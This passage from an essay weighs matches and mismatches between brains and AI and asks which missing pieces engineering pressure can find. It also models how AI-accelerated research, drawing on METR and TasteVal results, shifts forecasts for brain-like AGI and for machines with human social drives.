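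Any extrapolation from the matches between brains and AI should also account for the mismatches. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) finds four algorithmic parallels, including learning from prediction errors and hierarchical attention. Antikythera's *Ourselves* lists familiar differences, such as spikes, the complexity of real neurons and the brain's heavy use of feedback. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* adds that cortical neurons fire only about once every ten seconds on average, and that up to 90 per cent of the pulses reaching a synapse may fail to release neurotransmitter.

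| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| In both brains and successful AI | Edge detectors; temporal-difference errors; predictions of a range of rewards |
| In AI, with a disputed or partial match in the brain | Attention; next-word prediction; backpropagation; grid-like units |
| In brains, with no widely adopted counterpart in AI | Sparse spiking; unreliable synapses; computation inside dendrites; many innate training signals |
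| In successful AI, with no known counterpart in brains | Exact weight sharing; numerical position tags; copying a trained network; pooling what thousands of identical copies learn |

Counting the matches and differences would be a mistake, because one can split or merge the entries at will. Some differences may also concern hardware more than algorithms. For example, a network with a few layers and a lot of feedback can do some of what a deep network does by passing a signal through the same layers repeatedly. Marblestone suspects that much of a neuron's chemistry carries out steps that a computer performs in a line of code, such as rescaling all the neuron's connections together. However, the clear matches are mostly in early vision and reward learning, where the problem is well defined, so they are weak grounds for expecting a match on problems that neither field can yet state precisely.

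### What performance can select for

Engineers keep whatever improves a measured result, so they are more likely to find a missing piece if they can measure progress towards it and somebody wants to pay for it. Learning from few examples meets both conditions, because a model that needs less data is cheaper to train and works in fields where data are scarce. Energy efficiency also meets both, since a conversation with a system like ChatGPT takes at least 100 times the power of a human brain, by the estimate in The Transmitter. Continual learning is harder to measure, but customers want assistants that remember what they learned last month.

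These pressures will produce a solution, but they favour the brain's solution only if it is the best one on a computer or one of very few that work at all. The theorems on convergence do not establish either condition for learning algorithms. For example, an engineer who can store every conversation and retrieve it exactly has less need for the brain's way of consolidating memories.

Human social drives are a more serious exception. Companies can select for models that users like, but a model can please its users without anything resembling affection or shame. The selection acts on behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour.

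Engineers may still be able to build part of the mechanism without neuroscience. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed of a mistake made in front of a scientist he admires, even though innate circuits can't contain the concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that some circuits learn to predict innate reactions such as flinching or laughing, so that abstract ideas come to trigger them. The word "spider" can then cause fear even though fear of the word isn't innate. Engineers could easily build such predictors, and might do so for other reasons. But they have little reason to arrive at the particular set of innate reactions that makes people care about one another.

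This exception doesn't make neuroscience a bottleneck for brain-like AGI as defined here, which need not share the brain's drives. Marblestone, summarising Byrnes, says that a capable system needs far fewer innate drives than one with human-like ethics. It probably needs something like curiosity, but developers can get that by selecting for performance, because curious learners discover more. Neuroscience might still limit the pace of building a brain-like AGI with human-like motives. If the fourth piece in the model is social drives, capable machines arrive after 8 years and machines with human social instincts after 30. Byrnes studies those instincts partly because he fears such a gap.

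Marblestone's theory makes the division less clear. If the drive to make eye contact or copy adults also lets children learn so quickly, some social drives are among the pieces needed for capability. He concedes that language models learned language without such drives, so the drives can't be essential to every way of learning a skill. They might still be essential for learning it from as little experience as a child has.

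### The pace of search in late 2026

Forecasts based on how fast engineers made past discoveries are becoming less reliable, because AI now does part of the searching. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

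In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. They compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the test measured judgement more than programming. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Byrnes had predicted that language models would remain research tools in the same category as a search engine or a software library. The *TasteVal* result counts against that prediction, although people had set the problems.

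In the model, doubling the speed of engineering brings the first three pieces forward to 2, 3 and 4 years, so brain-like AGI arrives after 4 years instead of 8. Neuroscience would then have to become more than five times as fast to affect the date. This supports step 5, but only for pieces that engineering can find. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where performance can guide a search. Most of the search is also among designs related to today's language models, and searching those faster may lead to AGI that is not brain-like.

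Faster engineering does not speed up work on the fourth piece, so the gap between capable machines and machines with human social drives grows from 22 years to 26 unless AI also speeds up neuroscience. AI can already help to trace neurons in microscope images and propose theories, but if an experiment requires a mouse to grow up among other mice, researchers still have to wait for it to mature.
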